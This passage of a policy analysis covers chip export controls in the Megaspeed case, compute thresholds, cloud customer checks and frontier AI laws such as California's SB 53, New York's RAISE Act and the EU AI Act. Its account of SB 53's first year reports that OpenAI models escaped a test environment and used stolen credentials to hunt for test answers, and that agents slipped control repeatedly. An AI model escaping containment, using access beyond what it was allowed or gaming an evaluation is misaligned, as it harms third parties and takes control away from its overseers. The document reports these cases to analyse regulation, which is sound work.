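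Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It became a political issue in October 2025, when a newspaper investigation prompted a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the Commerce Secretary. The letter described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned cloud company. It said that Megaspeed had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips, nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year. It also said that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Cotton was relaying press reports and asked the department to investigate.

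The department had been investigating since 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, issued in November 2026, the departments promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred", but did not say that one had.

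On December 8, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, for conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China, in part on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Two people already facing charges in the case, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, had worked with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to Gulf News, prosecutors allege that the defendants misled Super Micro about where the servers were going and deceived people who came to inspect them. The indictment describes Megaspeed, which is not one of the three defendants, as a company that purports to offer legitimate cloud services but also helps to divert chips.

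Little of this has been proven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is believed to be in China. A fourth man, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to his part in the wider case, which prosecutors say involved $2.5 billion of Nvidia technology. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census would add little if Nvidia or the Commerce Department already had a reliable record of where those chips were.

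Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House investigators had questioned him for more than 11 hours. Part of the hearing concerned his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

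Huang's admission and Sun's guilty plea are better evidence than the unproven claims about Megaspeed. They establish that chips reach China illegally, but not how many. The Justice Department's count of seventeen defendants in six investigations includes only people who were caught. Other governments are also investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers.

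The chronology also suggests why a supplier cannot police its chips alone. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In July, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for servers with Nvidia chips and urged him to order 256 of them. If that is true, Nvidia's ban did not stop people connected with Megaspeed from trying to buy Nvidia chips through another company. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

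### Location checks and the defence bill

Congress is close to changing the export rules. On December 8, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), it includes three bills on chip exports: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of both parties support the new controls and that Congress could pass them within days.

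The AI Overwatch Act, as approved by a House committee in January 2026, would let Congress review and block licences to export advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. Negotiators may have changed both bills.

The Chip Security Act addresses the problem that the Megaspeed case raises. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Secretary up to one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips that companies export or transfer abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must help establish whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department chooses whether it is hardware, software or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's approved site.

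One candidate is a location check based on the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × (delay in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply may have an innocent cause. A chip that is switched off or offline doesn't reply, so someone has to go and look. Nvidia has its own tracking technology, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described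 in testimony as a tool to detect and prevent smuggling.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits give smugglers time to prepare, and says nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice for this reason. The allegation that defendants in the Super Micro case deceived inspectors strengthens the objection. The bill's wording does not rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them. Rehman also considers a year too long. The year is a maximum, but the committee's text also limits the duty to techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect, which favours audits and location checks over anything more ambitious.

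More ambitious mechanisms are far from ready. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four grades, from deployable now to speculative. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations is two grades lower, because it still needs research and has no working prototype.

Engineers have proposed three ways to build such a meter. The first would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which checks a licence and reduces a usage allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. If some circuits fail, others can serve as backups, but each one is physically exposed. The second would seal the AI chip in a case with a separate guard processor that inspects everything going in or out. This design is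 easier to protect, but it has a single point of failure and may slow the chip down. The third would reuse counters already in the H100. It is the cheapest and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest, because the counters are meant for finding faults and the chip's owner can reach them through its built-in software.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began at the end of 2026, officials could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because the meters depend on the cooperation of a few manufacturers, and so few companies may dominate chipmaking for only about that long. Since no chip can withstand every attack by a state, Ansari would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals that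 nuclear inspectors use.

### The data centre as a trigger

A data centre is much harder to hide than a chip. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, relied on this by requiring anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. The rule applied to clusters whose machines were in one data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

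An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to about

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform the 10²⁶ operations of the order's threshold for models in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 29 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about three days at the same rate. xAI built a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024, so a single developer could have reached the threshold while the order was in force.

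The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the chip model and on the bit length of the operations, which the order did not state. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would be enough if 8-bit operations were counted. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the threshold also covers clusters with fewer chips as chips improve. A regulator would have to specify the bit length, as the export rules do, and revise the threshold from time to time.

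A trigger based on a cluster's theoretical speed has two advantages over one based on a training run. It applies before anyone trains a model, because the owner knows the cluster's capacity when ordering the equipment. It also covers experiments, post-training and inference, which a count of the operations used to train one finished model can leave out. A company that trained ten models of 5 × 10²⁵ operations each in one large cluster would not cross the American threshold for models, but the cluster's owner would have had to report the cluster.

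The same breadth makes the trigger a poor guide to risk. A cluster above the threshold might be used only to answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. A smaller cluster can still complete a very large training run, given more time. Developers can also spread training over several sites, which further weakens the monitoring of individual facilities.

Electricity use can help check what owners report. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Training the open language model BLOOM, from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts, so its cluster did not stand out as a modern one does. Ansari reports that infrared images can also reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often such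 monitoring raises false alarms.

Regulators could build on existing registers of data centres. Since 2024 the EU has required the owners of most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 140 times that much power. The EU created the register for energy policy, and it does not record which chips a building contains or who rents them, but legislators could require owners to report this too. They could also attach conditions to the building permit or grid connection that a new site needs. Permits come early, often years before a model exists, but permit conditions would not cover existing buildings that a company refits for AI.

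Ansari regards Executive Order 14110 as proof that a government can run this kind of reporting scheme, but accepts that nobody tested the reports against a company that wanted to mislead. Even calling it proof that a government can run the scheme is generous, because the order was revoked before the Commerce Department finalised the permanent rule it had proposed in September 2024, which would have required quarterly reports.

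### Checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent computing instead of buying chips, and customers who could not legally import the chips can do the same. At the December 3 hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott called this a workaround to evade export controls or violate them outright. US rules have mostly treated shipping a chip as an export, and using it remotely as a service that needs no licence. In January 2026, the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to let the Commerce Department control such use.

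In January 2024 the department had proposed a different approach, a know-your-customer rule modelled on banks' checks. It would have required every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to establish whether each customer was foreign, verify foreign customers' identities, and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking.

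The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later. The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on an order against foreign hacking that Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in force. The department could therefore finalise the identity checks without a new law, but the 2024 proposal was not binding.

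*Governing Through the Cloud*, which appeared two months after the proposal, sets out a much larger part for cloud providers. It gives them four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, networks and customers' models | Prevents thieves from copying a model's weights |
| Record keeper | Stores basic facts about who used how much computing | Helps investigators trace a model after an accident |
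| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of what they report | Confirms that a developer has reported a run above a threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off service | Refuses computing to a developer without a required licence |

The rule proposed in 2024 would have covered record keeping and a small part of verification, and only for foreigners. It had no minimum size, so it would have applied to a foreigner who rented one small server for a website. *Governing Through the Cloud* would extend these requirements to American customers who use computing on the scale of frontier AI. A high minimum would also narrow the rule, since a provider would have to examine only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more.

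A provider could apply such a minimum by counting chip-hours. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without opening the customer's code or data. A provider's total is incomplete if the customer also rents from other providers or owns chips. Providers would have to share their totals or send them to a regulator.

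Telling AI training from other work is harder than adding up hours. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier labels 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about one flag in six will be correct. Looking only at very large jobs would remove most of the false alarms. Customers who disguise their work are a more serious problem, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against them.

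One objection to these checks is privacy, since companies keep medical records, private messages and other data on rented machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* would address this by limiting routine checks to billing and basic technical data. These can show who a customer is and how much computing they use, but not which data a developer used or whether it ran a safety test. "Confidential computing", which protects data even while a machine is processing it, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing other information, but using it this way for AI training needs more research.

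Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. A rival that knows the date and size of a training run can estimate when to expect a new model, and the big cloud providers often compete with the developers they serve. Google, for example, develops its own models and also rents computing to Anthropic. A regulator could receive the figures directly and forbid the provider to use them for anything else, but the provider's engineers would still know them. A developer that owns its data centres would have to check itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same duties to computing that a company supplies to its own staff. This would close the legal gap, but the checks would lack the independence that made cloud providers attractive for this role.

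If only American providers check their customers, a developer can also avoid the checks by renting in another country. Foreign governments may not want their hospitals and ministries to use a provider that reports to Washington. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that the scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it. Chip controls give the United States some influence over foreign providers, since it can make record keeping a condition of a licence to buy the chips. But a provider that already has enough chips, or needs no licence to buy them, has little reason to accept such a condition.

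### Capability, purpose and chips already sold

A regulator that solved these problems would know the location of every advanced chip, the owner of every cluster and the name of every large customer. It would still not know what models trained on those chips could do, because the same number of chip-hours can produce models with very different abilities.

The regulator also would not know what the work was for. A model that learns from DNA sequences uses a chip in the same way whether its developer wants to design a medicine or a pathogen. A large inference job might be running a tutoring service or an automated fraud. A customer's identity and stated purpose offer some guidance, but the provider can seldom confirm the purpose.

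Export controls also have limited reach over chips already sold. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would apply to chips that companies export or transfer once the requirement begins, not to the millions already in use. A model with open weights can run on any of them. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, for example, take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H200 chips, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A company could therefore run the model on a single server, far below the cluster rule's 100,000 chips. It would need no cloud account or new export licence, and it would use about as much electricity as a small office building.

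## Company size: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A cloud provider's records show how much computing a developer uses, but little about how carefully the developer works. Legislators can instead place duties on the company that develops a model and base the extent of those duties on its finances. California was the first US state to pass such a law for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. His veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect in January 2026. New York has since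 copied most of it in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

### A definition in two steps

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the statute, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model or has only begun a training run in which it intends to use that much compute. The status has no end date, so a company that trains one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller.

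A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue does not have to come from AI or from California. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would therefore be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, while a start-up with $400 million in sales of AI products would not. If the start-up's revenue reached $600 million in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2027.

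Most of the work falls on the upper tier:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses, languages and restrictions | Summarise risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
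| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state within 15 days | No further duty |
| Public statements | Do not mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead the public about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report a danger | Provide an anonymous internal channel |

A framework is a company's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and controls the internal use of its models. The statute does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), the bill only makes developers say whether and how they manage these risks. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within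 30 days.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

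SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. The Attorney General can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its report faces no fine, although an employee it punishes for reporting a danger can sue it.

### When a covered company releases a smaller model

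Some of these duties, such as keeping a framework and protecting whistleblowers, apply to the company as a whole. Others apply to a particular model, such as the release report, which is due each time a developer offers a new or substantially modified frontier model to outsiders. But even the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, so a company in the upper tier may have few duties for many of its products.

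Suppose a large developer has trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then releases another trained with 6 × 10²⁵. SB 53 does not require a release report for the second model, and the developer need not apply its framework to it. If the second model causes a serious incident, SB 53 encourages but does not require the developer to tell the state. The main exception is the whistleblower rules, which cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. A safety employee could therefore warn the Attorney General about the smaller model, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

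Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan. A company can apply its framework to such models voluntarily. SB 53 does not mention distillation, so a distilled model's training compute would probably be counted separately from the original model's. A company's size determines how heavy its duties are, but most of those duties still depend on each model's training compute.

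### New York's changes

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, combined a 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the new version on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

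The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the RAISE Act's original text and adopts California's definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It also requires nearly the same framework and release reports. New York requires developers to report an incident sooner than California does, within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan point out in *The new frontier* that it has no whistleblower rules like California's.

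New York's biggest addition is a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of supervision. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a listed company need only name owners of 50 percent or more. A developer that operates without a current statement owes $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid share. That is $365,000 a year, a small amount for a company of this size. But the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will at least be able to see which companies consider themselves covered.

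A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation if they would improve safety and transparency. California's emergency services office receives the reports under SB 53 but has no comparable power, so new duties there would need a new law.

### The case for regulating the company

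Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for entity-based regulation in July 2025, before California passed SB 53. They argue that the main trigger for frontier AI rules should be a feature of the company, such as its research spending, and that the rules should cover its risky activities as a whole. They would keep some rules for particular models and uses. They also think that much about frontier risk is unknown, and that regulation's chief task for now is to help officials and the public learn more.

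They argue in part that models change too fast for a statute to define. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations was meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But o1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and its training almost certainly fell below that threshold. Developers also build new systems by fine-tuning and combining old models, so it is hard to say when a model is new. If every small change counted, developers would constantly have to file paperwork, but a definition that ignored small changes might miss an important one.

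Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having a covered company report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. The company would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. SB 53, by contrast, requires a report for each "substantially modified" model, so it needs a definition of that term. It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks when a change is big enough, which gives them considerable control over when a report is due.

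Company-wide duties could also address dangers such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the systems that keep a model under control. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a skilled autonomous agent might have no secret information about biological threats, while an older, weaker model does. If a company let the agent query the older model, it could create a risk that separate tests of each would miss.

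They cite finance and insurance as precedents, because products there change quickly and US law often sets a firm's duties by its size and other features. They think large AI developers could pose similar systemic risks. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one AI system, one successful attack on it could disrupt many of them at once, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. Bad behavior in one model could also cause problems elsewhere in the company that developed it if staff use that model to build or monitor others.

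The comparison with banks supports supervising companies, but it also shows a weakness in SB 53. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's books and measure its capital against an agreed standard, whereas SB 53 creates no inspectors and there is no agreed measure of whether an AI company is sound. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed, though Illinois has since adopted an audit duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a model-based trigger for company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 has such a trigger, but limits most of its duties to frontier models.

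### Labs without revenue

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company's sales depend on its prices, its marketing and its other businesses, none of which make a model better at designing a pathogen. Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the law uses compute to identify models that might be dangerous and revenue to identify companies that can afford to comply. The law's stated aim is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) likewise defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate and narrow.

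But frontier developers are rarely short of money. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. A company that can pay that can also afford to write a safety plan, even if it has no customers.

This matters because some well-funded labs put off selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and intended its first product to be a safe superintelligence. If a lab like this trained a frontier model and had no affiliate with large revenue, it would stay in SB 53's lower tier. If it also kept the model to itself, it would not have to produce a release report, a framework or a summary of the risks of internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents, be honest in its statements and protect whistleblowers, but it would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report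 an incident.

A test based on spending would catch such a lab. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also has a spending test. Four invented companies show how the results differ:

| Company | AI research spending | Revenue | Trained a model above 10²⁶? | Large under SB 53? | Covered by the $1 billion test? |
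|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with no product | $1.5 billion | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer with one large model | $300 million | $10 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer of many smaller models | $2 billion | $3 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Small start-up | $50 million | $20 million | No | No | No |

The developer of many smaller models spends the most on research, but SB 53 does not cover it. Research spending is therefore a better guide than revenue to who is working at the frontier, but it is harder to define, since revenue is a standard item in a company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers work meant to produce reasoning comparable to or better than typical human thought, and a company could dispute which of its projects fit. A law could apply its heavier duties to any frontier developer that exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold, which would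 cover both the lab and the retailer.

Companies might also restructure to stay below a threshold. SB 53 blocks the most obvious method by counting affiliates' revenue, so a parent with $2 billion in revenue can't escape the upper tier by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The law doesn't count the revenue of a minority investor that pays for a lab's computing but doesn't control the lab, however large the investment. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to spot anyway, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

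Splitting the computation may be harder to catch than splitting the revenue. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 4 × 10²⁵ in post-training, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company would be a frontier developer. This may be sensible when a small firm adapts an unrelated company's open-weight model, but less so when the two companies plan the work together. The rule on affiliates does not help because it applies only to revenue.

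Small companies can also do harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite DeepSeek's models, which fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in 2025 even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about evasion. They accept that regulating large companies would not be enough if many groups could build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, but they still think it would be necessary, because the most advanced developers would pose risks of their own. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal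 liberty. Entity-based regulation can therefore give early warning of dangers at the frontier, but it offers little protection once dangerous abilities have spread.

### The first year in California

California has no public list of the companies SB 53 covers. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other leading developers to cross it soon. The biggest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made the commitments in those frameworks legally binding, and a dispute about one of them began within weeks.

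In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

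The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows that enforcement depends heavily on how precisely a company writes its own framework. If the framework is vague, the company can more easily argue that it complied, so a company could lower its legal risk by promising less.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. According to KQED, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing.

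KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was not catastrophic as the statute defines it. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED thinks this exception covers OpenAI's test, but that is debatable, because the test was designed to measure hacking and OpenAI had not asked the models to escape.

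This gap arose because SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow, not because of company size, since the law was written for companies like OpenAI. Wiener called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York defines an incident the same way, so its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. However, New York's new office could require reports of such escapes by regulation.

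California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can also rest on violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, the state learned more from an investigation than from the reports SB 53 requires.

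The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026. SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 1, 2027.

The Department of Technology has the same deadline for its first yearly review of the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell early and easily that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Counting research spending would bring in the labs without revenue, but outsiders would find a private company's spending hard to check. A lower compute threshold would cover more of the leading developers' models, along with more small companies. The department can only recommend changes, which California's legislature would have to pass. If it did,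 New York's definitions would stay the same until its own legislature acted, so a developer could be in the upper tier in one state and outside the law in the other.

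## Placing on the market: the provider under the EU AI Act

Most of a developer's duties under the EU AI Act depend on the first supply of a system or model in the EU. By contrast, a lab can be a frontier developer under California's SB 53 before it has offered anything to anyone. Legislators took the EU Act's first-supply trigger from the EU's product-safety laws, which cover goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, documents the result and attaches a CE mark to declare that the product complies. It can then sell the product anywhere in the EU. Officials inspect goods on sale and can order a recall.

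A sale leaves contracts, web pages and customers, so officials can usually confirm it without relying on the seller's word. The duties fall on the company that designed the product, which is normally best able to change it. A foreign company that wants European customers can't avoid these duties by staying abroad. But unlike most manufactured goods, AI models can cause harm while their developers are still testing them, and both developers and customers keep changing them after release.

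### Supply and first use

The EU AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. If a bank commissions a chatbot from a contractor and offers it under the bank's brand, the bank is the provider.

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working product such as a chatbot or the transcription app. Three terms describe how a system or model reaches its users:

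| Term | Applies to | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making available | Systems and models | Supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity | A reseller offers the app to another hospital |
| Placing on the market | Systems and models | Making it available in the EU for the first time | The app company first offers the app to European hospitals |
| Putting into service | Systems only | Supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose | A hospital builds its own triage system and starts using it |

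A hospital that builds a system for its own staff can therefore be a provider without selling anything. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, and much of the dispute about models that developers keep for themselves comes from this difference.

According to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), a developer can place a model on the market by opening an API, uploading the weights to a public website or building the model into its own chatbot. The provider must then have technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold normally also have the additional duties for systemic risk.

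The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are intended for a purpose the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the system, keep records and carry out a conformity assessment, which in some cases requires an outside examiner called a notified body.

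### Suppliers outside the EU

An American company that offers a model to customers in Spain has the same duties as a French one. For AI systems, the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when someone uses the system's output in the EU. Suppose a bank in Madrid sends its loan applications to a contractor in Brazil, whose system scores them and returns the results. The Act covers the contractor, even though nobody supplied its system in the EU. Without this rule, European companies could avoid the Act by sending sensitive work abroad.

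The limits of the output rule are unclear. A recital refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, but the article does not mention intention. A foreign contractor can't be sure it is outside the Act if its client forwards a report to Europe without telling it. The rule applies only to systems, so a developer that supplies a general-purpose model only outside Europe does not become its provider in the EU when someone in Paris reads text the model generated.

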